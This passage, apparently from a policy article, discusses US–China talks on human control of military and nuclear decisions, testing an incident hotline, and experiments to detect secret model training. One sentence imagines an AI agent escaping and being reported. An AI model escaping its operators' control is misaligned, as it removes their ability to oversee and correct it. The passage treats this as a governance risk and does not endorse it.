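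War on the Rocks warns that talks can become an end in themselves, but adds that they can be useful even without good faith. Once two states have described their normal behaviour, a departure from it can serve as an early warning.

### How to tell promises from restraint

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December. If they publish a joint text on human involvement in military decisions, it could clarify whether that involvement covers every target or only the start of a major operation. If the Chinese version again mentions only human control in general, Bessent probably overstated the agreement. Russia's signature would also matter, because the promise about nuclear launch decisions so far covers only two of the three largest arsenals.

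The two governments could test the incident channel with unannounced drills and publish how long each side took to answer. A Chinese reply within ten minutes, at night and without a leader's approval, would be good evidence that China has changed the habits Freeman describes. The first real incident would be a harder test. If one side reported an escaped AI agent before the other had found it, both would have reason to trust the next report.

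Verification could also be tested by experiment. One team would try to train a model secretly at a large data centre while another looked for it using power records, reports from the chips and a few site visits. The test would mainly measure how often the inspectors detected the secret training, how many weeks they took and how many trade secrets they learned. The United States could do this alone, with American companies acting as both teams. If inspectors reliably found the hidden work within a few weeks, governments could realistically negotiate a limit on training. If it took them a year, governments would do better to concentrate on hotlines and rules of conduct.
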